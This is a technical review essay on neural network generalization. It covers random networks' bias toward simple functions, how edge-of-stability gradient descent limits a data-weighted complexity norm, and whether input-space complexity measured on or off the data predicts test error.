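Enumeration is impossible for 784 pixels, but a theorem can cover all of them if random networks have the same statistics at every input. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, prove a result of this kind. They consider very wide ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights that classify strings of n bits, written as −1 and 1, by the sign of a single output. For any given string, they ask how many bits one has to flip to reach the nearest string in the other class. When n is large,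 the average is at least

√(n / (2π ln n)).

For 784 bits, this is about 4.3. If you flip random bits instead of the best ones, the number needed grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3, or roughly 260 flips. A classifier chosen uniformly from all possible tables would need one well-chosen flip or two random ones.

A rough calculation by De Palma and colleagues explains why changing the output's sign takes fewer chosen flips than random ones. Suppose the output is typically of size 1. Flipping one random bit changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2/√n, which is 0.07 for 784 bits. Random changes partly cancel, so the total change after h flips is about 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 when h is n/4. Someone who can choose the bit will pick the one that moves the output furthest toward the opposite sign. The best of n changes is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations,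 or 0.26, so four such flips are enough to change the sign.

The distance is closely related to the critical sample ratio, since an input is critical at a given radius exactly when its distance is no greater than that radius. In an exhaustive search with random networks, 45% of random 50-bit strings and 29% of random 150-bit strings were one bit flip away from a string in the other class. For a uniformly random table, the share would be practically 100%.

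The theorem also shows that, on long strings, random networks are biased toward functions that ignore small changes to the input. These functions have short descriptions, but so do many functions that are sensitive to small changes. Parity, for example, has a very short program, but flipping any bit changes its output, so De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability is exponentially small in n. For activations such as tanh, the distance grows with n at the same rate but can be smaller by a factor exponential in the number of layers, which fits the sharp effect of depth on tanh networks in the grid experiments.

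### Random strings and real digits

In the theorem, the statistics of a pair of outputs depend only on how many bits the two inputs share. A string that depicts a 7 therefore has the same expected distance as random static. Any difference between them in a trained network must come from training.

De Palma and colleagues looked for such a difference in networks they trained to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST images reduced to black and white. The networks averaged 98.8% accuracy on test images. For random strings, the average distance to the boundary stayed close to the theoretical 4.33. For correctly classified digits, it was 10.61 for training images and 10.47 for test images. Misclassified digits were much closer to the boundary, averaging 1.42 for training images and 2.30 for test images.

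Training more than doubled the distance around most of the digits but left it almost unchanged over the whole domain. The ellipse experiment showed a difference in the same direction, but here the softmax cannot be responsible, because the distance depends only on the sign of the output. The distances may be somewhat too high, because they come from a greedy search that flips the most effective bit at each step and can miss a shorter route. The greedy search agreed well with exhaustive search in random networks with inputs of up to 150 bits, but an exhaustive check is not feasible at 784 bits.

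### From a finite table to a whole domain

The theorem of De Palma and colleagues applies to every string of n bits, and they note that it extends to continuous inputs on a sphere, with squared distance in place of the number of flips. The theorem describes an average over random networks at each input and depends on a symmetry that training breaks. The seven-bit results also cover every input and include trained networks, but they apply only to those 128 strings. The results for photographs concern the sampled images and inputs near them.

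Some measures are easy to estimate over the whole domain from a sample. The critical sample ratio is an average, so 1,000 uniformly random inputs estimate it with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points in any number of dimensions. A thousand photographs would not give this estimate, as the distances of 4.3 and 10.5 show. Extending frequencies measured on a grid to the whole domain would also require a manageable number of dimensions and a limit on how fast the function can change between grid points, such as a Lipschitz constant.

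The seven-bit network can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible tables, so it is informative that random weights favor the simple ones. On 784 black-and-white pixels, a complete table has 2⁷⁸⁴ entries. The MNIST networks of De Palma and colleagues have about 1.2 million weights, or 39 million bits at ordinary precision, and listing the weights describes the function. Every function such a network can compute, even one that memorizes random labels, therefore has a far shorter description than a random table. A meaningful claim of simplicity bias on this domain has to compare these functions with one another. For the CIFAR10 experiment, one could measure the critical sample ratio of the same 250 networks at uniformly random inputs and see whether the networks that are simplest around photographs are also simplest there.

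## What gradient descent controls: complexity weighted by the data

A random network is biased toward certain functions before it sees any data, and gradient descent adds another bias. For small networks trained with squared error, gradient descent limits a complexity measure whose formula includes the data distribution. The training inputs determine how much each bend in the function counts, so nobody has to choose a region to measure over.

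### Large steps and sharp minima

At each step, gradient descent changes the parameters θ by −η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a bowl. If the bowl has curvature λ in some direction, a step takes the parameters from a distance z from the bottom to (1 − ηλ)z. When ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so the parameters close in on the minimum. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, and a small deviation grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where

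λ_max ≤ 2/η,

with λ_max standing for the largest curvature in any direction. Minima that meet this condition are stable, and larger steps require flatter minima.

The curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about this limit, 2/η, and then stays near it, a regime known as the edge of stability. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies its theory to any parameters with curvature below the limit, whether or not training has converged.

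### From curvature to a weighted norm

The stability condition applies to the network's parameters. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) derived what it implies for the function, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input that fit the training data exactly. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to many inputs. Qiao and colleagues removed the exact-fit assumption for one input, and *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) removed it for many inputs.

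Write the network as

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ ReLU(wₖ·x − bₖ) + β.

Neuron k has a direction uₖ = wₖ/‖wₖ‖ and a threshold tₖ = bₖ/‖wₖ‖, and it is on wherever uₖ·x > tₖ. The product |vₖ|‖wₖ‖ is the change of slope at its crease. The path norm is the sum of these products, and the weighted path norm multiplies each one by a factor g:

‖f‖_g = Σₖ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖ g(uₖ, tₖ).

To define g, let X be a training input chosen at random, and set

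g̃(u, t) = P(X·u > t)² · E[X·u − t | X·u > t] · √(1 + ‖E[X | X·u > t]‖²).

This multiplies the squared share of inputs beyond the threshold by their average distance past it, and then by a factor that depends on their mean. The weight g(u, t) is the smaller of g̃(u, t) and g̃(−u, −t), where g̃(−u, −t) is the same calculation for inputs on the other side of the threshold. The two sides are interchangeable because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so a neuron facing the other way makes the same crease and its output differs only by an affine function.

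For any network that meets the stability condition, Liang and colleagues prove that

‖f‖_g ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L),

where R is the greatest distance of a training input from the origin and L is the training loss, defined as half the mean squared error. With an exact fit, the last term vanishes.

The exact-fit case has a short derivation. Take the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters at each training input, and average these gradients. The largest curvature of the loss is at least the squared length of that average. The output bias β contributes 1 to the squared length. A neuron that is on for a share p of the inputs, which lie on average m beyond its threshold and have mean c, contributes

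p²(‖w‖²m² + v²(1 + ‖c‖²)) ≥ 2|v|‖w‖ · p² m √(1 + ‖c‖²),

because a² + b² is never less than 2ab. The right-hand side is 2|v|‖w‖g̃. Summing over neurons gives 1 + 2‖f‖_g ≤ λ_max ≤ 2/η, which rearranges to the bound.

The derivation also shows why the measure depends on the data. When a neuron is off for an input, small changes to its weights do not affect the output or the loss on that input. A neuron that is on for very few training inputs can therefore have large weights and still add little curvature to the loss.

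### Data spread evenly from −1 to 1

Suppose that the inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, the share of data beyond it is (1 − t)/2, their average distance past it is also (1 − t)/2, and their mean is (1 + t)/2. The weight is then

g(t) = ((1 − t)/2)³ √(1 + ((1 + t)/2)²).

With a step size of 0.1 and an exact fit, the weighted norm can be at most 9.5. The table shows how large a single bend could be if it alone contributed the full 9.5.

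| Threshold | Weight g | Largest change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.00000018 | 54 million |
| 1 or more | 0 | No limit |

A bend at 0.9 can be about 800 times as large as one at 0 and add the same amount to the weighted complexity. Trained networks don't necessarily have such bends, since they must also fit the training points between 0.9 and 1. But if those points have noisy labels, a sharp bend near the edge can fit the noise while adding little to the weighted complexity.

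Outside the data interval, g is 0, so the weighted norm does not constrain the function there. The earlier function A is zero on the data interval and zigzags outside it, while B does the opposite. All of A's creases are at or beyond the edges of the data, so its weighted norm is 0. B's weighted norm is about 7.4, so B cannot be a stable minimum for step sizes above about 0.13. A network can represent A with neurons that face outward and never activate at a training input. If the labels are all 0, this network is a stable minimum for any step size up to 2, and gradient descent started there leaves the zigzags unchanged.

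Mulayoff and colleagues observed this lack of control when they trained the same network from the same starting point with several step sizes. The largest step size produced a function that was flat in the middle of the data but bent comparatively sharply outside the data's range.

The weight g on a crease depends more on how much of the data lies on each side of it than on whether any is nearby. Suppose that half the inputs are uniform between −1 and −0.9 and the other half between 0.9 and 1. At 0, in the middle of the empty gap, g is 0.33. At 0.95, in the middle of a cluster, it is 0.0022, about 150 times smaller. A neuron with its threshold at 0 affects half of all the training inputs, even though none are nearby. Stability therefore constrains the function in some regions without training points, but only those with plenty of data on both sides.

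### Weight decay and the unweighted norm

Weight decay, a common addition to the training loss, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For a single neuron, v² + ‖w‖² is at least 2|v|‖w‖, with equality when |v| = ‖w‖. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can always make these two sizes equal without changing the function. The smallest possible penalty for a given function is therefore proportional to the path norm with g = 1 everywhere.

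*Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (DeVore, Nowak and colleagues, 2023) defines the corresponding quantity for a function rather than a particular network. The variation of a function is the smallest total Σ|aⱼ| over all ways to write it as a sum of ReLU neurons with directions of length 1 and output weights aⱼ. In one dimension, this is essentially the total size of the function's changes in slope, wherever they occur.

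Over the domain from −10 to 10, the changes of slope add up to 1,790 for A and 200 for B. A is therefore more complex than B by the unweighted norm, but perfectly simple by the weighted norm. Weight decay shrinks a neuron's weights at every step, even if no training input activates the neuron. It therefore limits complexity over the whole domain, whereas the stability condition limits it only where the data make g large.

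### The cost of many dimensions

The difference between the norms grows with the number of inputs, d. If the data are uniform in the d-dimensional unit ball, Liang and colleagues show that g(u, t) is proportional to (1 − |t|)^(d+2) near the edge. Halving a crease's distance from the edge therefore divides its contribution to the weighted norm by 8 in one dimension and by 4,096 in ten. The share of the data near the edge also grows with d. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 10% of the data in one dimension and 65% in ten.

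Liang and colleagues bound the generalization gap, here the difference between the training error and the expected error, by dividing the ball into a thin outer shell and an interior. In the shell they assume the worst case, so its contribution is proportional to its share of the data. In the interior, g cannot fall below a certain value, so they can convert the weighted bound into an unweighted one and apply known results. A thinner shell contains less data but weakens the bound on the interior. The best compromise gives a rate of n^(−1/(2d+2)) for n training examples.

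| Networks | Result for the gap | Rate | n = 10⁶, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-norm | Upper bound | n^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
| Stable | Upper bound | n^(−1/(2d+2)) | 0.53 |
| Stable | Lower bound | n^(−2/(d+1)) | 0.08 |

The numbers leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing rates but not for predicting errors. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for low-norm networks and about 4 million times as much for stable networks in ten dimensions.

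The upper bound is weak, but the lower bound shows that its dependence on dimension is real and not just the result of a crude proof. In high dimensions, the surface of a ball has room for exponentially many separate caps. Liang and colleagues place one ReLU neuron over each cap, active only there. These neurons add very little to the weighted norm, and turning different combinations of them on and off gives a huge family of functions that are hard to tell apart from samples. When d is at least 8, the lower bound shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/4), so the worst stable networks provably have a larger gap than low-norm ones. The comparison remains open in fewer dimensions.

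Even in one dimension, accuracy suffers at the edges of the data. Qiao and colleagues prove that stable networks can learn a function from n noisy labels with a mean squared error of about n^(−4/5), a nearly optimal rate. Their result assumes that the network's training error is no higher than the noise level, and it covers only an interval strictly inside the data. Liang and colleagues show that over the full interval, no method can guarantee a better rate than n^(−1/2) for functions with a bounded weighted norm. With a million examples, these rates are 0.000016 and 0.001. The edges are part of the data distribution's support, so this is a loss of in-distribution accuracy.

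### Neural shattering

The lower bound concerns the worst stable network, which gradient descent might never find. To check whether it does, Liang and colleagues trained a 2,048-neuron network on 512 points from the ten-dimensional unit ball. The labels were a linear function of slope 1 plus noise with a variance of 1.

With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the curvature hovered around 2/0.9, or about 2.2. Each neuron ended up active on at most about 10% of the training points, but the neurons kept large weights. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the thresholds cut the data into small pieces. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all neurons stayed active and their weights remained small. The reported errors were 1.105 for the shattered network and 0.055 for the other.

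The paper's text calls both numbers "train MSE", which normally means the mean squared error against the training labels, while in a caption they are labeled only "MSE". They make sense as errors against the noise-free target at the training inputs. A network that reproduces every noisy label differs from that target by the noise itself, so its error is about 1. If the errors were measured against the noisy labels, the network with 0.055 would be the one that had memorized the noise, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Another caption also supports the noise-free target, since it reports that training loss fell with dimension while "training MSE" rose.

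The shattered network had memorized most of the noise. But the result with weight decay is less impressive than the 20-fold difference suggests. In a ten-dimensional unit ball, a linear function of slope 1 has a mean square of only 1/12, so a network that always output 0 would score 0.083. The experiment mainly tests whether a network resists noise. The two runs also used different step sizes, so weight decay may not account for the whole difference.

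Other experiments in the paper, in five dimensions, support the theory more directly. Raising the step size while keeping step size times training time constant left more neurons active on only a small part of the data. As the sample size n grew from 32 to 512, the error of networks without weight decay fell only as about n^(−0.1). At that rate, 16 times as much data reduces the error by about a quarter. With weight decay, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5), so the same increase would reduce it by more than three quarters.

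### Deep and shallow parts of the data

Real data are not uniform in a ball, and many networks do well with thousands of inputs. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of data make the stability condition effective. Its main tool is half-space depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any hyperplane through the point leaves on one side. On a line, this is the smaller of the shares to the left and right of the point. The center of a symmetric cloud has a depth of about ½, and points at the edge have depths near 0.

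A neuron can bend the function inside the region of depth T or more only if its threshold passes through that region. At least a share T of the data then lies on each side of the threshold, which keeps g above a minimum. The generalization gap is therefore at most the sum of two terms. The first is for the deep region, where the stability condition limits complexity. The second is the share of data in the shallow region, where the proof uses a worst-case bound.

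The extreme case is data on the surface of a sphere. A hyperplane can slice off any single point, so a network can devote one neuron to each training example. For n distinct inputs on the unit sphere and any labels of size up to D, the paper constructs a network with at most n neurons that fits every label and has

λ_max ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n.

For 1,000 examples with labels of size 1, the curvature is at most 1.003, so this network is stable for step sizes up to about 1.99. On a sphere, the stability condition therefore does not prevent memorization.

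The same construction works whenever each training input lies outside the convex hull of the others. This is likely true of most images in pixel space, since test images rarely fall inside the hull of the training images. A test image outside the hull has a depth of 0 relative to the training set. If only depth in pixel space mattered, the theory would give almost no guarantee for images.

For data from J balls, each in its own flat, low-dimensional subspace of dimension m, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove a bound on the gap that shrinks as n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. In their tests with 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate in spaces of 10 to 500 dimensions. In 50 dimensions, a network trained on points from the lines had an error of 0.07 against the noise-free target, while one trained on points from a sphere had an error of 1.02. Most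 neurons in the sphere network were active on less than 10% of the data, but many in the line network were active on 10% to 40%.

The theorem explains the rate better than the size of the error. The bound also contains the factor J^(4/m), which is 160,000 for 20 lines.

MNIST images are only roughly low-dimensional. In a comparison using 30,000 inputs and the same target function, a network quickly fit the noisy labels of random Gaussian inputs but resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps on MNIST inputs. Its errors on MNIST were larger for images of low depth. A flat network that memorizes nearly all the MNIST labels probably exists, so the stability condition alone cannot explain the delay, and the path gradient descent takes toward a minimum must matter too.

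Adapting to a subspace also leaves the function uncontrolled outside it. If all the data lie in a plane through the origin, the part of a neuron's weight vector perpendicular to the plane does not affect its output on the data. Making that part a thousand times larger changes neither the curvature of the loss nor the weighted norm, but makes the network about a thousand times steeper in some directions away from the plane. The bound on the gap still holds because the risk depends only on inputs in the plane.

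### Weights that come from the domain

DeVore and colleagues use a weight that vanishes at the edge of the domain but doesn't depend on data. Neurons that are on only near the boundary count less, because they contribute little to the function's average size. The resulting class of functions is strictly larger than the unweighted one, yet the approximation error can shrink at the same rate for both as neurons are added.

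*Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (Li, Shi and Zhou, 2026) studies the interpolants with the smallest weighted norm of this kind. For ordinary ReLU neurons in the unit ball, the paper's weight is (1 − t)^((d+2)/4), where t is the neuron's threshold and d is the dimension. Near the edge of the ball, the weight from gradient descent on uniform data is proportional to the fourth power of this. At a threshold of 0.9 in ten dimensions, the power of 1 − t is 10⁻³ in the paper's weight and 10⁻¹² in the gradient descent weight, so the gradient descent weight penalizes such neurons far less.

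The weighted norm can be finite even when the unweighted norm is infinite. For example, a one-dimensional function with a bend of size 1/j at 1 − 2⁻ʲ for every positive integer j has an unweighted norm of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite, but a weighted norm of about 0.9.

If every point of the ball is within a distance h of a training input, the error of a minimum-norm interpolant is at most proportional to h^(3/4). Li and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible when every input is at least a distance proportional to h from the boundary. In that case, a neuron can be on only in the strip between the outermost inputs and the boundary, where its weighted cost is small. Because the neuron is 0 at every training input, even a learner that finds the simplest interpolant by this measure cannot detect it. Unlike the results on stable minima, the theorem assumes noise-free labels and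 does not address whether gradient descent finds the interpolant.

### Classification losses and deeper networks

The theory of stable minima depends heavily on squared error. Most classifiers instead use the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy, which flattens out as the network becomes confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, construct networks that output γ or −γ at each of n evenly spaced inputs, matching any set of labels. The largest curvature of the loss is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For 100 inputs and γ = 20, that is about 0.0004, small enough for gradient descent to remain stable with very large steps. The network can therefore memorize random labels at an arbitrarily flat minimum. Qiao and Wang recover good guarantees only between the outermost regions where the predictions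 remain uncertain, and only under further assumptions.

The weighted norm does not carry over to deeper networks as it stands. Nacson and colleagues prove that some function has an infinite weighted norm, so networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate it stably with any fixed step size, but a network with two hidden layers can represent it at a stable minimum. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues expect that extending the norm to deeper networks will be difficult. The bounds on the generalization gap also assume plain gradient descent and idealized data, such as points drawn uniformly from a ball.

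Experiments suggest that control is also uneven in networks deeper than two layers. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained networks with two hidden layers to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10. When training reached the edge of stability, they continued one copy with the same step size and another with half that step size, which temporarily moved the second copy away from the edge. Staying at the edge sped up learning on mislabeled images and on images the researchers had pushed far from the center of their class. It slowed learning on typical images and on those near the class boundary.

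The effect largely disappeared when Kwag and colleagues pushed the images equally far in random directions, so distance from the center was not enough by itself. In a smaller controlled experiment, outliers that shared a direction produced rarely active neurons with large weights, much as in neural shattering. With cross-entropy, only the mislabeled images still benefited, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew. These experiments measure the loss on groups of training images rather than the complexity of the function, so they do not show that a weighted norm governs deeper networks.

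## Which region predicts error on new data from the same distribution

The stability bounds for gradient descent weight each bend in the learned function by the data on either side of it. This weighting does not show whether complexity measured on the data predicts test error better than complexity measured elsewhere.

### The argument from expected error

The argument for measuring complexity on the data starts from the definition of risk as an average over the data distribution. Inputs outside the support have probability zero, so two functions that agree on the support have the same risk. A given function's complexity outside the support therefore cannot affect its error.

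For example, flattening the zigzags of the earlier function A lowers its mean squared slope over the domain from 22.5 to 0 but leaves its risk unchanged. This is a good reason to average the density of creases over the data distribution, as Patel and Montúfar do.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that complexity on the support predicts error. A function that returns 0 everywhere is as simple as possible and may be wrong on every input. Low complexity can suggest low error only if the function also fits the training data. The argument also doesn't show that complexity outside the support is useless for prediction, because one quantity can predict another without affecting it.

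### Gaps in the support and shared weights

One objection is that researchers measure complexity at a finite number of points, and the support contains many more. A function can be flat around every training input and climb steeply between them. Its mean squared slope is then 0 over the training set but not over the data distribution.

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024) state in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the mean squared slope over the distribution exceeds its average over m random inputs by at most L√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where L is the Lipschitz constant. The factor L cannot be right in general, because doubling a function's outputs quadruples its mean squared slope but only doubles L. For a function with one output, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sample averages, gives L² instead. With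 50,000 inputs and δ = 0.1, the bound is then about 0.0055L², which is 0.55 for L = 10 and 55 for L = 100.

The constant L only has to hold on the support, so this objection doesn't make the function's behavior on the rest of the domain relevant. But the inequality assumes that the inputs are independent of the function, so it applies to fresh test inputs but not directly to training inputs, which helped determine the function.

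The other objection is that a network uses the same weights on photographs and on static. Networks with larger weights may be steeper everywhere, so their slopes on static could predict their test error even though static never affects that error. In the simplest case, where networks differ only by a constant that multiplies the output, their slopes rank in the same order whichever region is measured. How well each region predicts error in practice therefore has to be tested.

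### A comparison of 2,160 networks

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings. The networks had 2 to 65 layers with 1 to 65,536 neurons per layer, and differed in activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and the spread of the initial weights. The main comparison used 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR10 training image correctly, so their generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) equals their test error.

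For each network, Novak and colleagues averaged the Jacobian norm of the class probabilities over the test images, a calculation that does not require labels. Networks with lower norms tended to have smaller generalization gaps. The relationship looks strong in the scatter plots, although the paper gives no correlation coefficient. It also appeared on CIFAR100 and the other image datasets they tried.

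A low parameter count did not predict low error, since the best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Training loss also correlated poorly with the gap.

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect: correct or random labels, training with or without shifted and flipped copies of the images, ReLU or an activation that levels off, and small batches or the full training set. In each comparison, the choice that reduced the generalization gap also reduced the Jacobian norm.

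The number of transitions between linear regions was a less reliable predictor of the generalization gap. Transitions were counted along closed paths through sideways-shifted copies of a test image, which kept the paths close to realistic inputs. The count changed in the same direction as the gap in every paired comparison except small-batch versus full-batch training. Across networks of different sizes, however, it did not generally correlate with the gap, because it depends strongly on the number of neurons. Both measures used inputs at or near the test images, so choosing a suitable region does not by itself make a measure predictive.

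In their larger comparison, Novak and colleagues related the Jacobian norm to test error but measured it only at test images, so the study does not show that these were the best place to measure it. They compared regions in the ellipse experiment, but for a single architecture and without relating the differences to test error.

### Confidence and individual test images

The softmax may explain part of the Jacobian norm's success, because it lowers the norm wherever the network is confident. Suppose a network with ten classes and equally steep raw outputs gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on 20% of the test images and 0.999 on the rest. The average norm is then 0.065 by the formula given earlier. If the probability is 0.5 on only 10% of the images, the average falls to 0.033. The average is thus nearly proportional to the share of images the network is uncertain about, and a network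 that is uncertain about more images will probably make more mistakes.

This may be why the Jacobian of the raw outputs predicted test error less well. It also suggests that this measure is more informative on test images than on training images, because a network that has fit its training set is usually confident there but can be less certain on new images.

Novak and colleagues then asked whether the norm at a single test image predicts the loss on that image. They plotted 1,000 test images for each of five networks per dataset. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

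The softmax also explains these cases. The Jacobian norm doesn't depend on the true label, so a network that is 99.9% sure of the wrong class can have as low a norm as one that is 99.9% sure of the right class. A low norm at an image indicates a stable prediction, not necessarily a correct one. The average over a test set can still rank networks by error if networks with more errors also have more uncertain predictions.

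### Slopes across network widths

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, come closest to comparing regions with the same measure. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR images, in some cases with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. The smallest convolutional network had 510 parameters and the largest about 1.6 million. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the smallest width at which the network could fit every training label), and then fell again. This pattern is called double descent.

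Their measure is

√( (1/N) Σₙ ‖J(xₙ)‖² ),

where J(xₙ) is the Jacobian of the raw outputs at input xₙ and the norm is the spectral norm. They call it the empirical Lipschitz constant, although it is an average over inputs and not a maximum. At the training images, it rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, much like the test error.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed, Gamba and colleagues also evaluated the measure at test images and at four sets of 50,000 random inputs. In two sets, they drew every pixel independently, from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution matched to the average color and spread of CIFAR-10. They drew the third set from the surface of a sphere and made the fourth by adding strong random noise to images. The curves for all these inputs also peaked at the threshold, and the values at random inputs were close to those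 at the training images.

The product of the layer norms, the upper bound for the whole domain, also peaked near the threshold. Even a large overestimate can rank networks correctly if it is too high by a similar factor for every network.

Gamba and colleagues suggest a common cause, which is a possible mechanism for the shared-weights objection. They measured how far the weights in each layer had moved from their initial values, relative to the size of those values. In almost every layer, this distance also peaked at the threshold. Wider networks fit the training data with smaller relative changes, which may keep the function smooth both on the data and far from it.

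In the ellipse experiment, class probabilities were much less sensitive near the data than far from it. Gamba and colleagues used raw outputs and found little difference in sensitivity between training images and random inputs. This would be expected if the softmax caused much of the contrast in the ellipse experiment, although the networks and training labels also differed.

### Would either region do?

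Within these families of networks, slopes on static would have predicted which widths had high test error about as well as slopes on photographs. But only width varied within each family, and many quantities peaked at the same width, including the curvature of the training loss. Matching a single test error curve therefore can't show which of these quantities would still predict error if they stopped varying together.

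In the same paper, the relationship was reversed early in training. Every network started with a slope close to zero and almost random predictions. Over the early epochs, the slope at the training images rose while test error fell rapidly, so steeper networks had lower error. Among networks of different widths compared at the end of training, steeper ones had higher error. Even the relationship between on-data complexity and test error therefore depends on what else is held constant, such as how well the networks fit their training data.

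Measurements in different regions can also differ. In the fully connected networks of Humayun and colleagues, creases became much denser at the training images than at random inputs for part of training. Testing which region better predicts error would require networks that are equally steep on test images but not on static, or the reverse. If the networks differed only outside the support, their risk would be the same, by the argument from expected error. But trained networks that differ on static will usually differ somewhat on the data too, so their test errors could still differ.

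### Spikes at noisy training points

A function can be highly complex near the training points without having high error on new data. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the correct output is always 0, but noise has changed the label of each of the 100 training examples to 1 or −1. An interpolant can be 0 except for a narrow triangular spike at each training input that reaches the noisy label. Each spike extends a distance h to either side of the input, where h is small enough that the spikes don't overlap.

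The mean squared difference between this interpolant and the correct function is about 67h. Inside a spike, the slope is 1/h or −1/h, and the spikes cover a share 200h of the interval, so the mean squared slope over the data distribution is 200h × 1/h² = 200/h. Narrower spikes therefore make the predictions better and the function more complex. For h = 10⁻⁹, the error is 6.7 × 10⁻⁸, and the measured complexity depends greatly on the inputs:

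| Inputs | Mean squared slope |
|---|---|
| Just beside the training inputs | 10¹⁸ |
| The whole data distribution | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10,000 fresh test inputs | Almost certainly 0 |

All three rows concern inputs in the support. The fresh test inputs best indicate the error here, even though they badly underestimate the mean squared slope over the distribution. A spike with a rounded tip would have a slope of 0 exactly at the training input, so one would have to check a small neighborhood around that input to find the spike.

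In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) show that, for some learning methods, an interpolant of noisy data needs such spikes to predict well. They study kernel regression, which builds a function from bumps centered on the training inputs and also describes certain infinitely wide networks. They measure smoothness with a norm that adds up squared derivatives over the region containing the data. In a fixed number of dimensions, they consider functions whose training error is a fixed proportion below the noise level. If such a function is also not much less smooth than the smoothest interpolant, its excess error stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance, however large the training set.

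A smooth function that fits a noisy label must also be wrong at nearby inputs. With n training points, each noisy label affects the function over a volume of roughly 1/n. A fixed share of the labels is noisy, so the total affected volume does not shrink as n grows.

To avoid this, Haas and colleagues add a small, very narrow bump to the usual smooth one. The narrow bumps fit the noise, while the smooth part behaves like ordinary regression with a penalty on complexity. With suitable heights and widths, the error approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows even though the function still passes through every noisy label.

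They obtained a similar effect in a network with 20,000 hidden neurons by replacing the ReLU with approximately

ReLU(x) + 0.014 sin(100x + π/4).

Haas and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network and one modified with a sine wave on 15 noisy points from a circle. Both networks fit the points, but the ordinary one predicted poorly between them, while the modified one had a test error close to the lowest possible. Removing the sine wave from the trained network and keeping its weights left the smooth part of the function.

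This is a counterexample to the claim that a good predictor must have low complexity near its training data, but it does not show that ordinary networks contain such spikes. Haas and colleagues prove that infinitely wide ReLU networks in a fixed number of dimensions do not overfit harmlessly in this way, at least when training keeps them close to kernel regression. For networks without spikes, complexity near the training points may still be a sign of harmful overfitting.

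### Geometric complexity and its later tests

Geometric complexity, the mean squared Jacobian norm, is an on-data measure. Dherin and colleagues compute it from raw outputs at training inputs, whereas Novak and colleagues use class probabilities at test inputs. Because the studies differ in both the measure and the region, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either.

Dherin and colleagues measured geometric complexity on the training set partly because this let them connect it to gradient descent. They prove that a network's sensitivity to its inputs is at most its sensitivity to its weights, divided by a factor that depends on the layers. Training methods that keep sensitivity to the weights low can therefore also lower sensitivity to the inputs. In experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates and smaller batches reduced geometric complexity and raised test accuracy,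 even though all the networks reached zero training loss.

They also added geometric complexity to the training loss as a penalty. Stronger penalties lowered the complexity and raised test accuracy for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network on MNIST. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the complexity themselves. But it does not show which region's complexity affects accuracy, because penalizing slopes at training images may also reduce slopes elsewhere.

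When the width of ResNet18 varied, geometric complexity followed double descent, like the measure of Gamba and colleagues. Test loss had a noisy U shape when plotted against geometric complexity, with high loss at both very low and high complexity.

Novak and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels were more sensitive, while Dherin and colleagues found that adding label noise during training reduced geometric complexity. The networks in the first study had memorized their random labels. Noise that a network does not memorize can discourage it from fitting every detail, which could explain why complexity fell in the second study.

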